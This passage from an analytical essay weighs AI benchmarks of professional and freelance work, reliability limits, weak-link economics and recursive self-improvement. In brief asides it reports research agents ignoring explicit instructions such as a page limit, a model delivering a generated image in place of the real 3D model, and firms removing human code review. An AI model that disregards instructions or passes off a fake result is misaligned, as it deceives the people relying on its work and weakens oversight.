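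GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, won or tied 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, and GPT-5 nearly tripled that. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). Read literally, this means that experts found the AI's work at least as good as a professional's on about three tasks in four. This is perhaps the best evidence for premise 1. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, needs far fewer steps for these tasks than its rivals, but those runs compare models only with one another, not with professionals, so they can't update the 74%.

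*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave a very different result. It tests AI on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers on Upwork to do, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

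In February 2026, the best AI matched professionals on 74% of tasks in one test of economically useful work and on about 4% in another. Brand and Burnham, in a comparison for the research institute Epoch AI, explain much of the difference. GDPval tasks mostly need text, while most projects in the index need pictures, video or 3D models, where AI has been weaker. The projects also take people about four times as long on average. Neither test is much like office work, because the AI gets all the information it needs at the start, delivers its work once, and never has to ask the client to clarify anything. In a third test, whose tasks come with folders full of irrelevant files, the best score that month was 30%.

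Scores on freelance work then rose sharply. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. As of 10 November, the newest version, Fable 5.2, had scored 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report by Welingelichte Kringen. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra was third with 20.8%.

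Part of the rise comes from better testing. Brand and Burnham note that the first AI systems had one hour per project and little of the right software. By July they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise their drafts, and Fable 5 had three times the budget of its competitors. Even so, the scores of models tested together in July differed by more than a factor of two, and the latest model scored roughly twice as high as every rival, so most of the gain probably comes from better models.

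One of the failed projects in July was to redraw a client's engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked good from a distance, but the prongs were crude. In another, GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture of a redesigned bathroom, but an image generator had made it up, and the actual 3D model was misshapen and bare. Welingelichte Kringen reports that AI still struggles most with projects in which many files have to be consistent with each other, and often with programming. It also cautions that 41% of these projects is not 41% of remote work, because the index leaves out conversations with clients and assignments that last for months.

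Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a similar test that a colleague ran earlier, the AI of the time failed every task. The 65% is a share of the points on a marking scheme, so it doesn't measure how much work the models would save the staff. A report that misses a third of its requirements may take as long to repair as to write.

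### Why reliability shrinks the time horizon

Whether a score allows partial credit matters more for longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI operates a computer, requires over 250 steps per task on average, up from fewer than 30 in the previous version. Most of its tasks involve carrying information between programs or services. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which uses the test, puts the median time for a person at about 1.6 hours. It reports one score for tasks finished completely and another that allows partial credit.

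The two scores can be far apart. Suppose an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the task. It finishes 74% of tasks with 30 steps but only 8% of tasks with 250. To finish half of the longer tasks, it has to get 99.7% of steps right. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so they do better than this, but they still fail more often on longer tasks.

Similar arithmetic applies to METR's time horizons. A 50% horizon of 16 hours sounds like two working days of labour, but few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Assume that failure is equally likely in every minute of the task. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

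chance of success = 0.5^(t/H)

For success at a rate q, the task can therefore last H × ln q / ln 0.5.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Starting from 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.4 hours |
| 95% | 0.074 | 71 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |

The same AI that has an even chance of completing two days' work can be trusted with only about 15 minutes of work if it must fail no more than once in a hundred tries.

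METR's measurements look somewhat worse than this. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in the spring of 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, not 5.2 hours. The most likely reason is that a task's difficulty doesn't depend only on its length. If a model fails certain short tasks every time, its success rate starts to fall at shorter task lengths, which reduces the 80% horizon. METR fits an S-shaped curve to its data, and extending such a curve through these two points gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. That extrapolation is rough, because a couple of hundred tasks, a few of which may be faulty, aren't enough to measure 99% reliability.

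METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its present tasks are that long. It also warns that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do whatever an employee does in two days. Programs can score most of these software tasks, and the people whose times METR recorded usually lacked the background knowledge of someone who has worked on the project for a year.

The idea of a time horizon may not apply outside software. The Center for AI Safety sorted its freelance projects by how long they had taken people and found that AI did no worse on the long ones. AI failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, but finished some illustrations in minutes that would have taken a person hours. The 50% horizon isn't well defined for work like this.

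### Work that a program can't mark

Reliability matters less when results are easy to check. If an AI succeeds half the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, running the AI ten times gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success, provided the failures are independent. This works for code that can be tested and for formal mathematical proofs. Business plans can't be checked this way, so someone would have to read all ten to choose one.

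Automatic marking also helps in training. Developers give a model huge numbers of problems, have a program score the attempts, and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. This works best for mathematics and code, the subjects in which AI has advanced most. For work that only an expert can judge, scores are scarce and expensive. Developers could use AI as the judge instead, but this has worked badly so far. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on its freelance projects, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators. To catch a fake rendering, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the proper software and inspect it, which AI was bad at.

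Research is the task that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers, who had spent months on the questions, could judge the results. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the open web.

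The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers they wrote were bad. On a scale of 1 to 6, the original researchers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs to find out why:

- The agents chose promising ideas, close to those of the human researchers, and then rejected them on the strength of tiny or artificial datasets.
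- They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never changed course in a major way after that.
- When reviews pointed out a weakness in the design, they added caveats to the text and left the design alone.
- They rushed, and finished with time to spare and over half the model budget unspent.
- They ignored explicit instructions, including the page limit.

These gaps are in judgment about what is worth doing and when the work is good enough, not in knowledge, so an examination in machine learning could miss all of them. In November, METR found that its staff had no use for any of the evaluations that AI had designed, which suggests that the problem persisted after Opus 4.8.

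Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents had been told to ask other AI systems for reviews as they worked, and in dozens of rounds those reviewers never recommended acceptance either. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. I think the age of the models is a more serious limitation, since newer ones had overtaken both by the autumn.

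Some evidence points the other way. AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, one at a workshop of the AI conference ICLR and one at ACL, the main conference on language processing. Kirgis and colleagues give this little weight, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. Peer review is also surprisingly random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The results on narrow research problems with a score to improve are more impressive. Agents have beaten human experts on some of these, for instance at speeding up the training of a small language model.

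### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a different diagnosis, which is that models do not learn on the job as people do. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast by tidying up transcripts or picking out good clips. He rated their work about five out of ten, and it bothered him that they did not improve. A human assistant who started at five would hear what was wrong, remember it, notice what listeners liked, and reach eight or nine within a few months. With a model, Patel could only rewrite the instructions and hope the work got better.

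Patel argues that people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they go. Current AI does little of this. Its weights are fixed, so it loses whatever it works out in one session unless somebody writes it down. If he is right, AI has changed the world so little because it learns little on the job, however capable it is.

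The zero in the ten-ability profile measures this same weakness. Developers work around it by letting the model read an enormous amount of text at once, up to whole collections of program code, or search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a newer method. When Astra runs out of room for text during a long programming job, it keeps notes and can search through everything that came before. Older models had to summarize their history each time and could lose the reason a fix had failed.

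The central question is whether good notes are enough. Much of what an employee learns can be written down, such as which client hates phone calls or which test always breaks on Fridays, and a perfect notebook would help AI a lot with that kind of knowledge. But Patel's point is about skill, which notes don't transfer very well. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and handing the next one a page of written advice. No pupil would ever learn to play. One counterargument is that AI starts out passable at most skills and that companies release a better version every few months. But those releases bring general improvements and don't teach the model how a particular firm does things.

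### How fast the gaps close

People have declared many abilities out of AI's reach, and many of those claims proved wrong. The most striking case of 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by trying things. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public with no special puzzle experience, and people can solve all of them. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when the test came out in March, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

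The set-ups differ in what the model can carry over from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model selects which notes to keep and has access only to those. In the other, it uses memory features that OpenAI designed for it, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models, while the 99.9% score measures what Astra can do with OpenAI's software.

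The gap between the two numbers bears on Patel's argument. On its lowest effort setting that still involves reasoning, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% on the same games with OpenAI's features. So, at least within a single game, a limit on memory largely explained what had looked like a limit on intelligence, and engineers could remove it. But a game lasts a few hours at most, so these scores don't measure learning over months.

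The result is even better by Chollet's standard. ARC Prize counts the moves a player needs, as a measure of how much experience it takes to learn the game, and Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation admits it had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI. But it declines to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world has neither. The count also starts only when the game does, so it leaves out the model's training.

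Progress has also been quick on the freelance projects, which only human evaluators can judge properly. The best score rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in four months. In February Brand and Burnham had expected this test to remain unsolved for longer than the other two. The rise counts against the view that work without automatic marking will lag behind games with a score, such as ARC-AGI-3. Skills learned on problems that a program can mark evidently carry over to some that it can't.

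Progress on everyday tasks may be less dramatic but broader. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a catalogue of American occupations. They found mostly gradual improvement across these tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of them. But they had chosen tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so the study doesn't show when AI will be able to do the rest.

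The Center for AI Safety now says that the score on freelance projects doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen. At 41.3%, the score can double only once more. Progress may well slow before then, since no model has yet completed any of the remaining projects. If it doesn't slow, AI will be able to do most short, self-contained freelance jobs some time in 2027, and the argument over premise 1 will shift to longer work, where learning on the job and judgment matter more. For anyone who defines human level by finished work, AI had not reached it by late 2026, and the two years that premise 3 allows have not yet begun.

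## Why one unautomated step can hold back the whole

Premise 2 is that AI can transform research and the economy once it does most cognitive work as well as skilled people do. This could be false even if AI reaches that level soon, because the remaining work could limit overall progress. If a process needs every one of its steps, a step that nobody has sped up limits the output of the whole process. Economists call such a step a weak link.

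### Amdahl's law

In a simplified example with invented figures, a drug takes twelve years to develop: four years in the laboratory to find a promising molecule, then eight years of patient trials and official review. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the four years shrink to about five months and the drug is ready after 8.4 years, which makes the whole process 1.43 times as fast. Even if AI found the molecule instantly, the trials and review would still take eight years, so faster laboratory work alone can never make the process more than 1.5 times as fast.

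The same sum works for any process whose steps follow one another. Let p be the share of the original time that goes into the steps AI speeds up, and let k be the factor by which it speeds them up. Those steps now take p/k of the original time, and the other steps still take 1 − p, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) but never passes it. This limit is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if parts of it have to run one after another.

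Partial automation can still produce a large speed-up, though the law rules out an unlimited one. If AI takes over the steps that account for 90% of a process's time, the process can become up to ten times faster, and at 99% it can become up to a hundred times faster. A tenfold speed-up of medical research would transform medicine.

It also assumes that the slow steps yield no more than before. Suppose one molecule in ten gets through its trials. If AI chose better molecules and two in ten got through, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long. Better work in the fast steps can therefore partly make up for the slow ones.

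### What the economy gains when some tasks become free

An economy is more flexible than a queue of steps, because people can often use more of one thing when another is scarce. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this flexibility. Nordhaus used it for capital and labour, but it also applies to tasks. When σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra left shoes are worthless. When σ is 1, a task keeps the same share of total spending however cheap it becomes. When σ is between 0 and 1, a task's share shrinks as it gets cheaper.

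The growth economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Call the amount done of those tasks F and the amount done of all the remaining tasks R. Total output Y then follows

Yʳ = a × Fʳ + b × Rʳ, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a and b say how important each group is. In a competitive market, the first term's share of the total equals s, the share of all costs that goes on the first group, and the second term's share is 1 − s. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so Fʳ shrinks to zero as F grows without limit. That leaves only the second term, and Yʳ drops to 1 − s times its old value. Solving for Y gives

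new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's ceiling. Amdahl's law adds up times, which is the same as setting r to −1.

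Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer at σ = 0.5, and less if σ is lower. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work as a whole accounts for a third of GDP, or half of labour's share, and find that an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3. The blog Conversable Economist (2026), whose author edits the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, reports a similar result, with GDP rising by 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

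These gains look tiny partly because the formula holds R fixed, which assumes that nobody whose task becomes free moves to one of the remaining tasks. Suppose people do all the work in an economy and half of it becomes free. If the displaced workers were just as good at the remaining work, R would double, and at σ = 0.2 output would rise by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.19. Retraining takes years and often fails, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

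Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values below 1, which suggests that σ is low. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of that literature with a mean of 0.3 and recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model σ must be lower still, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks. They see another sign of a low σ in computers' share of income in American business, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

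### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how weak links affect an economy over time, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs four players for as many minutes as it did in Mozart's day, while a factory worker produces far more than before. Factory wages rise with output, and concert halls have to raise musicians' pay too, because musicians could take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to them, the activity that improves slowest takes up a growing share of spending.

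The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates the bottleneck with an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double. Amdahl's formula also gives roughly a doubling if each activity starts with half of the effort. The essay describes the same pattern in recent decades, as televisions and food became cheap while health care and education took up a growing share of people's income.

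The disease also slows growth that starts out fast. Suppose AI raises productivity by 30% a year in a fifth of the economy and nowhere else, with σ at 0.5. In the first year, that fifth adds 6 percentage points to growth. But its prices keep falling, so after ten years it accounts for only about 6% of spending and adds less than 2 points, even though its productivity is still rising by 30% a year.

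Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expects much of the economy to use AI badly for a long time, especially government and the sectors it subsidises. He gives university faculty senates as an example. He expects these slow sectors to make up more of GDP as AI makes other sectors cheaper. Each sector also has its own bottlenecks. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast the regulator approves them.

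Cowen also uses the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, the worst performer sets the level for the whole team. Cowen thinks the worst performers will soon be the humans, and that much of newer models' extra intelligence will be wasted when they have to work with people. He guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. That is why he could call o3 an AGI two months later and still not expect an upheaval. He says compounding will make the world very different in a few decades, but an economy that grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2% is only about 16% larger after thirty years.

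A weakness of the O-ring argument is that the more a human holds back a team of machines, the more the firm gains by removing the human. Cowen's conclusion holds where firms can't do that, either because the law requires a person or because AI can't do the person's part.

### What Jones and Tonetti project

Jones and Tonetti turn the idea of weak links into a forecast by modeling automation as gradual. A person or a machine can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people do, so they take over one task after another. Part of output funds research, which improves the machines, and better machines automate more tasks, including research tasks. Growth therefore leads to more growth, though the tasks that people still do slow it down.

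One of their results bears on the puzzle of 2026. When a machine first becomes cheap enough to replace a worker, it costs exactly as much as the worker, so the replacement itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. On this account, we should expect little productivity gain when AI first matches people. But the argument only works if machines catch up gradually. If a single release takes a model from useless to far cheaper than an employee, productivity rises immediately.

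In the historical half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti find that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. To calculate this, they needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when machines took over each one. By its estimates, the share for the whole private business sector rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

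They then run the model forward under two scenarios, with σ at 0.3 in both. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Growth in this scenario starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so the American economy has not been on that path so far.

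In Jones and Tonetti's model, if 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. But in the slow version of the model, the economy looks the same for the next 75 years whether AI will one day do every task or always leave a few to people.

The paper's numbers are still changing, as a note in its March version said they might. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), estimated that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and the March version lowered that to at least 3. A February summary by Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), credits automation with around half of past growth. When Jones presented the work to Stanford alumni in May, growth in the fast scenario reached 13%. Through all these revisions,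 the slow and fast scenarios have stayed far apart.

Jones expects AI's effects to be large but to arrive late. He tells audiences that AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He adds that the harms could come sooner than the benefits, because an economy prospers only if all of its links work, while an attacker needs to break just one.

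### The objections to the model

Two of the critics think the model projects slow growth because it treats AI like earlier machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its building blocks. He suggests five changes:

- Research in the model improves machines at all tasks according to one fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim it at the bottlenecks, where the money is.
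- The model has only one kind of idea, so AI that improves AI can't pull ahead of everything else.
- Its settings come from the past forty years or more, and AI may change them, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.
- It has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.
- Person and machine never do a task together, so a better machine can't make someone faster at a task that still needs a human.

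The last point seems the strongest, because so much AI use in 2026 is of this kind. If AI makes the remaining human tasks even twice as fast, it loosens the constraint. Digital workers help less than they appear to, because the model already lets firms build as many machines as they can pay for, and a million digital workers who can't do the last task still leave it undone. Companies have always had an incentive to aim research at bottlenecks, so the historical data already reflect the result. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

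Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts Jones's model but disputes its inputs. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast version. He says that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. He expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, after which energy and similar limits would hold growth back. Jones's slower version puts such robots in the 2040s or later, and the blogger attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to this difference in timing.

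The blogger's evidence for the date is thin. He extends METR's time horizons to physical work, but METR measured mostly software tasks, and AI's progress has been uneven even among tasks done at a computer. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these jobs that growth requires.

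### Clancy against Besiroglu

*The Great Inflection?*, published in June 2023, is a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. If AI can do most or all of the tasks people do, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

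Besiroglu argues that growth accelerated for most of history because more people had more ideas, and better ideas supported more people. This loop stalled in the twentieth century because the human population can't grow by more than a few per cent a year. Digital workers could multiply faster than that, so AI would restart the loop. Electricity and computers didn't restart it because neither could replace a person.

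Clancy answers with a model in which an invention requires every task to be finished. If machines do half of the tasks almost instantly, invention is no faster at first, because people still have to finish the other half. Once the displaced people retrain and join the others, the work takes half as long. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while every task gets 1% harder, the extra people on each remaining task exactly offset the extra difficulty, and growth stays constant, which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century. In this model, growth can explode only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches 100%.

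Besiroglu thinks partial automation would be enough. He estimates that if AI could do 75% of all tasks, a tenfold increase in digital workers would have the same effect as doubling all human inputs, and he considers this conservative. If those tasks also account for 75% of costs, his estimate is about right when σ is one third. But at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, adding digital workers could never double output. The limit is 1.8 times the original level, or 1.4 times if σ is 0.2. Besiroglu's argument is stronger when he includes the people whom AI displaces. If labour were the only input and everyone moved to the remaining quarter of the tasks, output at σ = 0.3 could rise about sevenfold, a little short of the one or two orders of magnitude he suggests.

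Whether a sevenfold rise is explosive depends on how long it takes. Spread over ten years, it means growth of about 22% a year, which meets their definition of explosive growth. Over thirty years it means about 7% a year, and over a century 2%, a rate Americans have already had. Besiroglu accepts this, and says Clancy's case requires automation to take something like a century. He finds that implausible because the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade. Clancy points out that this computing power had not yet raised economic growth.

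Clancy expects the delay to come from "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots may be hard to build, and some jobs leave no written record that AI could learn from. Crops take a season to grow, and audiences want to see people perform. Besiroglu replies that many of these delays can shrink. Engineers now launch one rocket, watch it explode and redesign it, but they could launch dozens of different designs at once. Better simulations and experiments could replace many tests.

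Running many trials in parallel works well for rockets and less well for illnesses. A thousand parallel trials can compare a thousand drugs, but none can show in six months whether a drug prevents relapse over five years. Researchers would need an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts the later outcome, and they'd first have to wait five years to confirm that it does. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu thought any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% was reasonable. Clancy still thought economic models couldn't be trusted so far outside historical experience, an objection that also applies to models that predict slow growth.

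### Can people redesign the process?

For the next few decades, the pace of automation matters more than whether any task will stay beyond AI's reach, which is the question both sides tend to ask. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, a permanent human task makes no visible difference this century. In Besiroglu's example, automating three quarters of the tasks is enough if AI takes them over within a decade. The last few tasks determine the outcome only if AI has quickly taken over nearly everything else.

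The pace depends in turn on whether the slow steps are necessary. Many exist only because of how people have arranged the work. Lifts had operators until manufacturers put buttons inside, without ever building a machine that did the job as the operator had. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, shows why firms might rearrange work around AI in a similar way. In its model, production is a sequence of steps, and AI can run several neighbouring steps as one uninterrupted chain. Handing work back and forth between people and AI is costly, so a firm may give AI a step that a person does better in order to keep the chain whole. Gains can then come in jumps, because a small improvement in AI may join two short chains into a long one.

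Programming is the best test so far, because AI sped up coding before it sped up much else. In most companies, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company whose managers had told its programmers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, at that month's level of AI use, pull requests per programmer had grown by a factor of 1.8.

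The bottleneck appeared at human review, as Amdahl's law would suggest. After the order to double output, pull requests written by AI took 22% longer from start to finish than comparable ones written without it, and 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance. They also drew about 9% more comments from human reviewers. The reviewers had not become any faster, so the company kept pace by bypassing them on more of the work. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

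So far the shortcut has not obviously hurt quality. The number of changes that programmers later had to undo grew by a factor of 1.4, more slowly than the number of pull requests. That's only a partial test, because people only undo mistakes they notice, and fewer people were looking for them. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether customers got a better product.

Other companies disagree about how much human review to keep. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed developers in the autumn, describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to faster software development and another that wants an accountable person at every step. The software firm StrongDM is in the first camp, and its instructions to its AI agents forbid human review. Where people still review code, the volume can tire them until they skim or skip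 the review, which removes the human step without anyone having decided to. *Level Up!* also cites research in which AI shifted developers' effort to reviewing without changing their productivity.

The reviewers' case shows that a weak link can be removed within months, but software work is unusually easy to reorganize. A company can drop human review by changing its own rules, and it can usually undo a bad change the same day. Drug makers would need new laws before they could drop trials, and they can't undo the harm from a dangerous drug. Most of the economy lies between these two cases. For example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but ten years later, according to Jones, there are more of them and they earn more. Reading scans was only one part of their job, and hospitals have not yet found a way to do without the rest.

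## When AI that improves AI speeds itself up

Drug trials and hospital routines limit what AI can do for the wider economy, but AI research has fewer such obstacles. Nearly all the work happens on computers, and each new system can help build the next. Good expected an explosion for this reason. Yet premise 2 may be false even here, because a loop in which AI improves AI doesn't have to speed up. Suppose an AI helps its makers improve it by 10%, the improved AI helps them improve it by another 5%, the next version by 2.5%, and so on. AI contributes to every round, but the total gain levels off at about 21%.

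Many people call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but define it differently. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham compare the definitions in a note for METR. Some people, including Musk and Dwarkesh Patel, use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI at all. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for a loop strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic reserves it for AI that improves itself without human help. RSI has been going on for years by the loosest definition, but had not begun by late 2026 by the strictest.

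In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

### The condition for acceleration

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train an AI to a given level. This efficiency has risen quickly. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train an AI as good as GPT-2 by a factor of about 700.

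But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have had to keep adding research effort just to maintain the same percentage gains. AI can add to that effort without anyone hiring more people. Progress accelerates if better algorithms lead to AI that adds more research effort than is needed to offset the growing difficulty. If the AI adds less than that, progress slows unless companies keep buying chips and hiring staff.

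The outcome depends on three quantities. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows, over the long run, when research effort grows by 1%. Effort includes human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. The research uplift is how much effort rises when AI becomes more capable. The capability response is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient. If we call these r, u and c, progress accelerates by itself when

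r × u × c > 1

The product measures the strength of the loop. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, progress gradually dies out if outside inputs stay fixed. Good's explosion therefore happens in this model only if the product is above 1 and stays there, and any of the three quantities can fall as research proceeds.

### Putting numbers on the loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from public data, using a finding that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year. Efficiency has therefore grown about as fast as effort, so r is about 1.

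To estimate c, the model uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of capability that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. When developers double the computing power they use for training, the ECI rises by about 4.5 points, and the model assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In natural-log units, c is therefore about 6.5, since 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5.

With r at 1 and c at 6.5, u must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point must raise research output by about 15%, or nearly 17% if the gains compound from point to point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

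Nobody has measured u directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough check. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this gives

u = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

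or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

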